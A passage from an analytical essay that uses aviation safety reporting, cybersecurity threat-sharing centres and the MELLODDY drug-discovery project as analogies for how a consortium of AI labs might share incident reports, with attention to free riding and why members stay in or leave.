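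Court-ordered disclosure is a separate risk. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's employee safety reports. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), the judge noted that Congress could have made such reports confidential but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes the magazine, was among those estimating that about 98 per cent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, so the figure is better read as a warning than a measurement.

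The clearest withdrawals happened one level down, in each airline's programme for collecting employees' reports. Pilots at Delta stopped taking part in 2006, and the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. The airline, the pilots' union and the FAA had to agree to renew each programme every two years, and they disagreed about when an airline could punish a pilot who had reported a mistake. Delta and its pilots agreed to restore a revised programme in January 2009. American's returned that March, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) welcomed it as the last big one to come back. In 2010 the union for Comair's 530 mechanics pulled out of their programme, and FlightGlobal reported the union's claim that the airline had disciplined members who filed reports.

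In these disputes, the pilots and mechanics left because reporting had become too risky for them, which in the terms used for the labs is a rise in the sharing cost k. These do not look like the departures that the least core is designed to prevent. No two of the three parties could run the programme without the third, so there was no breakaway group that needed a larger payoff to stay. The remedy was a better rule on discipline. An AI consortium could fail in the same way if a company agreed to share incidents but its engineers feared the consequences of writing them down.

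### Cybersecurity: free riders who never leave

Since the late 1990s, the US government has encouraged companies in the same industry to exchange warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. Economists soon asked whether members would contribute.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that each spend on security until another dollar no longer pays for itself. When firms share information, each gets some of the benefit of its partners' spending, so it can reach the same level of security for less money, and it spends less. But each firm would prefer to receive information and give none.

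An agreement to share information can fail even if no firm leaves the centre, because each firm can spend less by secretly withholding its own information. In a simplified case, two firms each need 100 units of protection, and half of what each spends also protects the other if it shares its information. If both share, each spends 66 2/3 instead of 100. If only the first withholds, the second must spend 100, which gives the first 50 units of protection, so the first needs to spend only 50. If both withhold, each must spend 100 again.

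*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result. It models competing firms that choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Investment and sharing reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to larger firms and in markets where products are close substitutes. Stronger rivalry makes the pool less stable in the three-lab example, but it makes sharing more valuable in this model because better security can raise demand for both firms.

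The available counts look more like the first model. Automated Indicator Sharing is a free US government service that sends companies and agencies technical signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, roughly 3 per cent of the number receiving (about 190). However, a sector's sharing centre would count as one contributor even if it passed on reports from hundreds of members.

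Later figures are worse. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (2024) found in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that indicators shared fell by 93 per cent. A major contributor, a federal agency, had stopped supplying data because of security concerns. A pool can therefore lose most of its value when one large supplier stops, even if many members remain.

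The service is not a group of competitors, and the industry centres themselves seldom publish how many members contribute. Their membership fees do not reward contributions. The financial sector's centre, for example, sets its dues by firm size. A 2015 law protected companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests when they shared threat data. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so members could not count on the protection lasting.

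### What kept members in

| | MELLODDY | ASIAS | Cybersecurity sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by contribution | None | None | None; dues may depend on size |
| Access | Same trunk for all ten | Pooled results for all; comparisons need an airline's own data | Same warnings for contributors and receivers |
| Public subsidy | About 45 per cent of the budget | The FAA funds the programme | The government runs the indicator service |
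| Protection | Encryption and contracts | Anonymous data, limits on the regulator, disclosure exemptions | Partial legal immunity |
| Compulsion | None to join; no dropping out during training | None for airlines | None |

All three columns show equal access, public money and some protection against harm from disclosure. On paper, these pools resemble free sharing in the shared-access game, where no group gains by leaving as long as k is low and rivalry is weak. The designers mostly tried to lower k, by hiding the compounds, removing the airlines' names and keeping the inspectors out.

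The two pools with the better record also gave each member a benefit that depended on its own data. A drug company could train its private head only on its own assays, and an airline without flight recordings in ASIAS has nothing to compare with the average. In the indicator service, a company that contributes nothing receives the same warnings as one that contributes thousands. This fits the idea that members contribute more when their benefit depends on it, but three cases are too few to establish it, especially since the pools also differ in age, size and subject.

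Several things held each of the three pools together at once, and the subsidies rarely stopped while everything else stayed the same, so it is impossible to tell which support mattered most. Rosenkrans notes that business operators could join ASIAS at minimal cost, but it is unknown whether they would stay if they had to pay for MITRE's analysts.

### Pools that never formed, and members with little to lose

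Companies that expect to lose by pooling usually refuse at the start, so they never appear in the record as defectors. Suppose competitors discuss 20 pools, and only three form, all of which last. The survival rate among pools that formed is 100 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the proposals succeeded. Drug companies are often unwilling to share even failed compounds, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review. MELLODDY shows that ten companies would share a model trained on their secrets, but it is not evidence about the secrets they would have kept out of any pool.

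Members may also stay in a pool because they give up almost nothing by staying. A firm that only receives warnings has no reason to leave, and neither does an airline that submits its routine data and withholds the worst. The value at stake may also be small. The airlines' joint safety team identified 76 safety measures between 2007 and 2013, and only five resulted from confidential ASIAS data. Frontier developers would be asked to share findings that could harm them far more if disclosed, so an airline's willingness to share anonymous altitude readings is poor evidence that a lab would reveal an embarrassing incident.

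Another reason MELLODDY kept all its partners is that it ran for a fixed three years, stopped accepting new partners, and ended when the companies had the models they wanted. No company had to decide whether to keep contributing after receiving most of the benefit, which is when an AI lab would be most tempted to leave.

These cases also cannot test the least core against a rival rule. That would require knowing the value each breakaway group could produce on its own, and MELLODDY's headline results compare only the ten separate companies with all ten together, or 11 of the 1,023 possible groups. Every company's model improved by joining, but these results do not show whether the nine largest data holders would have done almost as well without the tenth. The project's main paper reports that more data kept improving the models but with diminishing returns, so the last company to join may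 have added little.
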